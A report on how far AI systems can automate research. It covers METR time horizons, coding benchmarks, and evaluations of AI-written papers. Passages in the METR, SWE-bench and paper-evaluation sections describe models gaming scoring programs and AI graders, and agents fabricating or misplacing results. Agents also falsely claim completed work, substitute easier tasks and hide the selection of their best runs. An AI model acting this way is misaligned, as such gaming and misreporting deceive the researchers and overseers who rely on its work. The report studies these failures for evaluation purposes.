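### What the discoveries suggest about the order

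AlphaFold and Evo 2 give the science-first path only weak support. They show that AI can outperform people at an important scientific task without any general competence, but the science-first path would need this to happen across most of research. Each specialised model covers a single step, and people decide when to use it and what its output means. Many such models could make science much faster while automating very little of it from start to finish.

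Companies are also relying less on separate specialised systems. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has bet on building one model for all tasks, and that some observers saw Google DeepMind's release of the co-scientist as a move in the same direction. Google DeepMind's head of science, however, calls the release an expansion, and the company still builds specialised models. If general models come to run the specialised ones, as Claude did with the binders, whether AI automates research before it reaches general competence will depend mainly on what the general models can do.

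Those general models now cover more of the research process, but they still need various kinds of help from people. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London stresses the fiddly, one-off laboratory tasks that a good student does almost instinctively, and thinks robots are far from managing them. This affects how fast science can go, but matters less for research automation, which leaves room for human technicians. The chemists' corrections in the Molecule.one project are better evidence that the models still lack something. If an AI system needs broad practical knowledge to work out why an experiment failed, experimental science will probably be automated late, which would favour the generality-first path.

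This support is modest, because the missing knowledge might be narrow. A model trained on many more failed reactions could learn which starting materials are incompatible without becoming better at office work. Some weaknesses are even easier to fix. Laura Luebbert and her colleagues found that general AI agents were not reliable enough at retrieving virus sequences from a public database, but that their accuracy rose to nearly 100% once they had a tool made for that task.

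Scientific training might also make models more generally capable. Researchers led by Yong Liu at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model on questions about protein folding, and it also improved at spatial and general reasoning. If this preliminary result holds for larger models and for everyday work, making models better at science would also make them more generally competent, and AI would be less likely to automate research long before it reaches general competence. But better scores on reasoning tests fall far short of showing that a model can do most people's jobs, and none of the systems in these cases had to do ordinary work alongside the science.

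## Software and machine-learning tasks with automatic scoring

Companies rarely say how often their models fail to make a discovery, or how long a person would have needed. Both are easier to measure for software tasks, because a program can score hundreds of attempts at the same task and researchers can time skilled people doing it.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, built the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and compared models with people on three sets of tasks.

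### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the time they take varies widely. The easiest set has 66 small programming steps that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. One of the longest tasks is to write code that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies while avoiding duplicates. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that its instructions are 3,000 words long and that experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

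METR first pays professionals to do the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.

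METR then puts a model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one-half. The number *β* controls how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

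A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR wants tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as debugging a complex system where every repair reveals another fault. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

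The people METR hires have never seen the project before, so its two-hour tasks represent what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

### From four minutes to a working week

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the first four. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports secondhand from the technology publication The Information.

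| Model | Release or measurement | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added by METR in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | In the November 2026 update | About one working week |

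METR considered its earlier tasks unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not have used them to measure a working week. The update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore supersedes the earlier figures for the strongest models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and found models weaker on tasks that call for judgement than on coding.

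Faisal gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by about ten each year. METR's original estimate, for models released since 2019, was about seven months, which multiplies it by about 3.3 each year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated an even shorter doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Faisal's longer figure, from November, is poor evidence of a slowdown, because METR changed the tasks and added newer models between the two estimates.

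Some of the speed may come from how the tasks are spread along the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

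The leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, so the trend during 2024 probably exaggerates their improvement, but the easy stretch can't explain the later gains. The increase from o1's 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is about four doublings in 14 months, or one every three and a half months. Even at 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be less than five months.

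Errors in the human times matter more for the horizons than for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the calculation, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The trend is less affected because doubling every human time would double every horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged.

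The check could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. That would make the longest tasks look shorter than they should, and METR would be underestimating the growth.

Even forecasters who follow this measure closely have had trouble predicting it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she had joined METR, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she guessed more than 100 hours. A working week of about 40 hours is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess, although the November tasks differ from the ones she had in mind.

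### What a five-hour horizon means for unattended work

An employer who leaves an agent to work alone usually needs it to succeed more than half the time. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at a 50% success rate (listed as 4 hours 49 minutes in Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*), but only 27 minutes at 80%.

These two numbers determine the curve. For *p* to be 0.8, (*t*/*h*)^*β* must be ¼. So (27/289)^*β* = ¼, which gives *β* ≈ 0.585. For *p* to be 0.9, the same expression must be ⅑, so *t* = 289 × (⅑)^(1/0.585) ≈ 7 minutes. A model that completes half of all five-hour tasks would reach 90% reliability only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes.

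Suppose someone gives this model ten separate seven-minute jobs overnight. On average one will fail, and if the failures are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%. The person then has to find any failures, which may mean checking all ten jobs.

If a program can check an agent's work, the agent can try again after each failure, so the 50% horizon is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. For work that nobody checks, the 90% horizon or something stricter is more relevant. This gives an advantage to the checkable parts of research, but ordinary software work has the same advantage because software companies also use automatic tests.

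Retrying has limits because failures are concentrated in particular tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More retries are unlikely to help with the tasks it always failed. But an employer who learned which kinds of task the model always completes could let it do those unsupervised.

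Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels. If that is right, models will become reliable at tasks of a given length some time after they reach 50% success on them. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings, or roughly a year at the current rate. Its 90% horizon would be about 20 months behind.

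The two horizons don't always grow together, though. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons on the original tasks as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Over the three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. This difference may have been chance, because on METR's newer tasks Opus 4.6 reached an 80% horizon of about an hour in February 2026.

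METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would ruin the result. If one task in fifty had a broken scoring program, even a perfect model would appear to fail 2% of the time.

### Too few long tasks, and too many ways to cheat

To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that are too hard for the model, and it ran out of them in 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January, METR had increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31.

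Opus 4.6 then succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

With so few long tasks, a few results can change the estimate a lot. Changing three of the 31 long tasks from failure to success would raise the success rate on them by about 10 percentage points. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, a rise from 50% to 60% at a given task length corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. The real effect would be smaller because METR also fits the curve to shorter tasks, but it could easily exceed the improvement between two successive models.

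This makes cheating a serious problem. A model can pass a test without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answers or writing code that recognises the test cases. Reinforcement learning can encourage this because it rewards whatever gets a high score. METR looks for cheating using language models, keyword searches and human reviewers. If it misses some cases, it overestimates the model's ability, but if it counts every suspicious run as a failure, it may underestimate a model that could have done the task without cheating.

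Newer models may still exploit their scoring. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as prone to this and good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but a model with this tendency would be hard to place on METR's scale.

Cotra doubts that the scale makes sense for very long tasks. One person has to debug a failing test because each step depends on the one before, but a good manager can split a year-long software project into pieces that many people work on at once. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to handle projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others.

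Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on a project benefit from understanding its wider purpose, and dividing up six months of work cleanly might itself take two months. Software teams can often list the pieces in advance. Research could be harder to divide, because a scientist may not know what the second experiment should be until the first is finished. Cotra suggests that a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture for a year might be doing a task that really is a year long.

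### Repairing and translating real software

Before time horizons became popular, companies usually demonstrated progress in coding with SWE-bench Verified. It contains 500 problems that users reported in open-source projects. The model receives the code and the report and writes a fix, and a program then checks it with tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about a third of the problems when the benchmark came out in August 2024. A year later the best score was about 75%.

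OpenAI recommended retiring the benchmark in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct repairs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

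Those faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the set. A model that wrote only correct repairs, without knowing the hidden tests, could therefore score well below 100%. Scores much above 84% are hard to interpret, because the model may have guessed what a faulty test required or remembered it from training. The earlier rise from a third to three-quarters is too large for these effects to explain fully, although contamination may account for part of it.

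A repair can also pass every test and still be unacceptable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected about half of the repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of their project's conventions. Tests that only run the program can't detect these problems, which matter to anyone who has to change the code later.

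Larger projects suggest that agents can do much more than such benchmarks require when the goal is precise. AI agents supervised by one engineer ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in 11 days. The port covered 535,496 lines. Cotra gives other examples from early 2026, including a web browser, a large game that an agent moved to a new platform, and a C compiler, which translates C code into processor instructions. She thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on software tasks as well specified as these.

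A port suits agents especially well because the old program already shows what the new one should do. An agent can give both the same input and compare the results. The engineer can't have closely read nearly 49,000 lines of code a day, so confidence in the port must come mainly from these tests. Someone building a new product has no old version to compare it with and must first decide what customers need.

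### Machine-learning research with a fixed score

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, gave AI agents and human experts seven machine-learning problems, each with a fixed scoring method. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. These agents found improvements quickly but gained much less than the experts from additional time.

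Models have become much better at such tasks since then. Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains a small language model, and the speed-up has grown from about 3 times to about 52 times over successive versions of Claude. A speed-up that large is possible only when the original code is very inefficient. AlphaEvolve sped up a training operation by only 23%, but Google's engineers already had good reason to optimise that operation. Anthropic's test therefore shows a large increase in engineering skill, but it does not show that AI research has become anywhere near 52 times faster.

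*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the most detailed recent test. It gave seven leading models 36 tasks, with two to 12 hours for each. In each task, the model started with a working but poorly performing program, improved it repeatedly, and got a score between 0 and 1 based on the starting program and an expert's solution. Each model tried every task three times, for 756 runs in June and July 2026.

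Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739, but cost about $90 per task. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 for about $17. The strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237 in average score, but by only 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted each model's best run out of three. Weaker models could often find a good solution, but less consistently. An automatic score makes this a minor problem, because anyone can run the model several times and keep the best result. In research without a score, someone would have to judge which of the three results to believe.

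Li and colleagues also examined where the runs went wrong. The agents were very good at producing programs that ran correctly, scoring 0.880 to 0.967, but less good at finding a strong approach early, scoring 0.473 to 0.612. The second measure is only a rough guide to the quality of an agent's ideas, because it uses the best score so far, and a good idea doesn't count until the agent has made it work.

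On model-development tasks, which are the closest to AI research, agents almost always produced working changes, but they were worse than on any other kind of task at keeping their gains and recovering from harmful changes. Notes from earlier attempts usually helped the next attempt at the same task but sometimes passed on a mistaken conclusion. Records from other tasks raised one model's average by 0.093 and slightly lowered another's.

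Reviewers considered the approach new in only three of the 252 best solutions (one per model and task). The others adapted or combined known techniques, and Li and colleagues conclude that current agents are more like "engineering optimizers" than fully autonomous researchers. That describes the results fairly, but the standard may be too high, since the scoring did not reward novelty and few human engineers would invent a new method in an afternoon if an old one worked. The study has no human comparison group and predates GPT-6 Astra.

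How much the lack of novelty matters depends on how AI research advances. If Clark is right that it advances mainly through engineering, agents that keep combining known techniques could automate a large part of it. If progress depends on rare new ideas, a success rate of about 1% is a serious limitation, unless a company can run the agents thousands of times and recognise the few good ones.

### What automatic scoring leaves out

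Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's researchers have listed several ways their tasks differ from ordinary work. Automatic scoring limits the form an answer can take and reduces the need for value judgements. The tasks don't involve working or competing with others, and few of them require careful use of a limited resource or have severe consequences for a single mistake. Research has all the features that these tasks lack or rarely have. For example, a team with enough computing power for only one large experiment has to choose it well, and a mistake in the design may waste the whole budget.

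Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far for programming, where models have gone from completing small fragments of code to porting entire programs as their time horizons grew. The objection is stronger for jobs without clear tests. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on a scoring program.

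Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents have a 35% success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are more than 30 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's own data.

Time horizons can still help answer which comes first, because METR has found similar exponential growth in fields other than software, though from very different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in every field doubled every 3.6 months, the current rate, a field with a tenth of software's horizon would be a year behind software, and a field with a thousandth of it would be three years behind.

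On these assumptions, AI would automate research and ordinary work within a few years of each other, whichever came first. The assumptions are generous, because AI may be improving so quickly at software thanks to training on automatic scores, and it could improve more slowly in other fields. METR's method also requires a person to finish the task and a rule for judging success. There is no such rule for choosing a research question, so nobody can yet say how far AI's ability to choose one lags behind its ability to write software.

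## Complete research papers written by AI agents

Producing a complete research paper involves more stages of research than a task that can be scored automatically. Agents can now produce a paper in a few hours, but papers are difficult to grade. To grade them, researchers have sent them to anonymous reviewers, shown them to scientists who had already worked on the same question, and asked scientists to list in advance the criteria a good paper must meet.

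### Anonymous peer review

The Japanese company Sakana AI and several university researchers built the AI Scientist, the first system to get an entirely AI-written paper past human reviewers. It divides the work among several language models. Given a broad topic, they look for open questions in published work, run several lines of computer-based experiments at once, analyse the data, write the paper and review it.

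With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops have a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, above the acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions, according to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026). The institute is Canadian, and its faculty includes one of the system's creators. The other two papers fell below the threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed. *Nature* published an account of the system in March 2026.

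People picked out the most promising work at each major stage before submission, so one paper in three is not the system's success rate. The number of discarded attempts was not reported, as with the announced discoveries in the natural sciences. Papers are also cheap to generate. If each of a system's papers had a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

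Peer review also involves a lot of luck. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

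Zochi, a system from the company Intology, later met a higher standard when its paper was accepted to the main programme of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. People helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. In July 2026, the Vector Institute still maintained that no AI-generated paper had met the standard of a main conference. That is consistent with Zochi's acceptance only if the human help means the paper doesn't count as AI-generated.

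The AI Scientist's developers also built an automated reviewer, which combines five reviews by a language model. It predicted ICLR's past decisions with 69% balanced accuracy, a measure on which random guessing scores 50%. Human reviewers in a comparable study agreed with each other 66% of the time. The automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers written with newer models and with more computing power, which the Vector Institute describes as a scaling law for scientific quality.

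AI reviewers are easy to fool. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that in an experiment called BadScientist, agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Rewording a paper without changing its content can also change its score. Newer models probably do produce better research than older ones, but rising scores from AI reviewers could also mean the models have become better at writing convincing papers.

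### Grading by people who know the question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who would not be easily impressed by a fluent paper. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

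The team used two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike its training data.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 in model credits, further credits for running experiments on specialised chips, full internet access and several AI reviewers to consult. The agents originally had five days, but the team added a sixth when both submitted drafts that their own reviewers still rated below the required standard.

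The authors scored the persona paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the detection paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). But they were impressed that the agents had surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and run hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators who answered a survey question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve.

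The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The trouble began when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable paper needs. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated a negative result there as settling the matter.
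- They did not respond creatively to criticism. The AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the authors later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- They did not start again when an approach failed. The detection agent had rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours. With about 110 hours left, it settled on arguing that no detector of this kind could work.
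- They managed their resources badly. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers ran past the conference's page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The team then repeated the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, in case OpenClaw had caused the earlier failure. The new agent found a dataset with real changes in the data, an improvement on the artificial changes used before. But it spent most of its time testing hypotheses and used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving little for a larger test of its best candidate. It also ended with a negative result and no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

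The two rejections are weak evidence about the success rate. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a weak accept or better. If that had been the true chance for each paper, both would have failed 49% of the time. The records of how the agents worked are more informative, because similar mistakes occurred on different questions and with models from two companies.

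The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents' reviews provide a partial check on this. An AI reviewer that was given only the finished document never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. One outside tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

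Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team released the reviews, and the agents' records for the paper that has since become public, so that others can check its interpretation. A subtler problem is that the agents had to submit a paper. A person could have told a supervisor that the project was not working, and some of the overconfident negative claims may come from the agents not having that option.

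A longer deadline would probably not have helped the agents much, even though they had six days and the authors spent months. The agents had only one question from each paper to answer, and the two Opus agents stopped with money and time left.

### Conditions that scientists set in advance

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more agents, including GPT-6 Astra, on more questions. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. The follow-ups covered quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and related fields, and could be done entirely in code. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers.

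Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, a description of the follow-up, and the conditions for success. About half of the follow-ups had no single number to improve. In one, the task was to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method could tolerate before its output failed, so the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question.

A paper counted as valid if its claims matched the work the agent had done (integrity), it included all the required material (completeness), and it met the scientist's conditions for a successful follow-up (sufficiency). GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times by answering a long list of specific questions about it.

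None of the 135 papers was valid, and 114 failed the integrity check. The table's third column uses a more lenient standard, requiring papers to meet only 90% of the conditions for success. The running times are from *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which re-analysed the files that Lee and colleagues released.

| Agent's model | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Papers that met at least 90% of the conditions for success (of 15) | Median running time (hours) |
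|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 2 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 19.5 |

The count of zero valid papers understates the agents' ability. The released judgments cover an average of about 79 criteria per paper, and failing any one of them made a paper invalid. If failures were independent, an agent that met each criterion 99% of the time would pass all 79 on only 45% of its papers. Many failures also involved paperwork. In 128 of the papers, required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate.

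Other failures were scientific. The grader found that 104 papers had inadequate analysis or explanation and that 83 missed scientific targets the scientist had set. GPT-6 Astra satisfied about 84% of the criteria for completeness and success, the highest share of any agent, but only four of its papers met at least 90% of the scientist's conditions.

To find out why, Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions in two settings but scheduled them in only one. It then built a completeness checker from the same faulty schedule. The checker reported that all 41 scheduled runs had finished, and the agent never noticed that four planned runs were missing.

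In 34 runs, the agent recognised a shortfall but reported it as a limitation or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol's new method did worse than the old one when trained on the full dataset, and missed the efficiency target. The agent tried hard to improve the method, then acknowledged the problem and started writing the paper. In 21 runs, the agent replaced some of the required work with something easier.

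These agents had no time limit, and the harness restarted each agent for up to five rounds unless the agent judged its paper complete. GPT-6 Astra still finished in a median of 1.3 hours. This resembles the early stopping in the shadow evaluations, although the tasks, harnesses and most of the models differed. DeepSeek V4 Pro took the longest and was among the weakest agents, and within each agent's set of papers, running time was not clearly related to quality.

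Another weakness is that GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers as well as those of competing models. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, re-grade the integrity of 30 papers. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's models first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last. The pass rate therefore depends a lot on the judge, but even the more lenient one failed most of the papers.

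Lee and colleagues did not ask human scientists to attempt the same tasks, so nobody knows how many would have passed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that a program that recalculates reported statistics found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it checked. Many published human-written papers might well also fail an integrity check that requires them to meet every criterion.

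### Invented results and misplaced ones

An integrity failure can mean that an agent made up a result, or only that it described real work carelessly. The grader's most common complaint, in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. Some mismatches were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training but the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

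Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They found 53 without proper support, 47 of which appeared in the agent's files with a different meaning. One agent gave a standard deviation as an error rate, and another reported a result from the old method as one from its own method. A third reported that its method multiplied the number of a certain kind of quantum operation by 1.57, which matched the time in seconds that one step had taken. After correcting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way.

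A misplaced number misleads readers as badly as an invented one. Misplaced numbers should be easier to prevent, because software could copy each result into the paper from the file where the agent saved it. But they are harder to catch afterwards. Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the agent's files misses nearly all of them. A language model that saw the relevant entries still accepted 19 of the 47.

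This evidence of carelessness covers only numbers. The grader also found that 68 papers falsely claimed to have completed some piece of work, which is harder to attribute to copying errors. A number can also be real and correctly placed but still mislead. In *InnovationEval* (2026), a test by Epoch AI that Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe, agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. They barely mentioned the selection or left it out, although they were aware of it, according to their records. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch AI removed the effect of selection beyond what the rules allowed.

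Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the same model in their shadow evaluations. There, the agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which was instructed to double-check them, caught every case. The findings probably differ mostly because Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception, while the integrity check also fails papers for honest mistakes.

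The newest models are much better at this. The number of papers that passed the integrity check rose from none for Claude Opus 5 to four for Opus 5.5, and from six for GPT-5.6 Sol to eleven for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5's improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the AI grader checked only a few headline numbers in each paper and could have missed mistakes elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a strict program that traces numbers to their sources, and it confirmed only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. The program misses about two-thirds of well-supported numbers, so a low figure does not show that the rest are wrong.

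### A community of 936 agents

People chose the question in both tests. A larger experiment on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss new papers, left more of that choice to the agents. For twelve weeks from August to November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked on computational research, mostly about AI itself. People picked the models, broad themes and budgets. The agents chose the hypotheses, designed and ran the studies, and exchanged about 9,500 messages. Each agent typically led one study, and together they produced 936 papers.

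Two AI judges then compared 202 of these papers with similar recent papers by people, without being told which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the average scores out of ten:

| | Agents' papers | People's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
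| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The high marks for rigour are hard to trust. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* reports that when reviewers followed up important criticisms by rerunning the code and checking the data, they overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. These cases had already attracted serious criticism, so the error rate among all 936 papers may be much lower. Even so, an AI judge that sees only the text can give high marks to a careful-sounding paper whose experiment does not work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose reviewers ran the code and caught errors that reviewers of the text alone had missed.

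The small gap in novelty scores understates how much less novel the agents' papers were. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. The agents tended to study small, freely available models and make minor changes to existing benchmarks. The budgets may explain part of this, since small models are cheap to study, but they can't explain why the agents found so few new questions about those models.

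A smaller test had a similar result. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers without human help on the research. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but gave them low marks for novelty and generality. During development, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agent produced, so the person who writes the prompt may still strongly influence the choice of question.

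The alphaXiv experiment can't show how independent the agents were, because the laboratories reported their own level of involvement and the organisers have not fully verified it. The organisers' report, dated 19 November, has not yet been peer reviewed. Times Higher Education reports that the organisers expect stronger models to make fewer coding and experimental errors, but say that original questions and lasting conclusions still depend on people.

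### Which weaknesses are likely to last

Agents have been improving quickly at meeting criteria that a scientist has written down. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5 met about 67% of the criteria for completeness and success, and Opus 5.5 met 80%. Fully valid papers could follow before long. Agents have so far produced none on the 15 questions, but an agent that could produce a valid paper on one question in ten would still have a 21% chance of failing on all 15, so the score of zero doesn't rule out that some agents can occasionally do it now.

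Such a success would be limited evidence of research judgement, because the scientists supplied the direction and specified what evidence would be enough. Choosing that standard is often the hardest decision in open-ended research, and the agents misjudged it badly in the shadow evaluations, where nobody had specified it for them.

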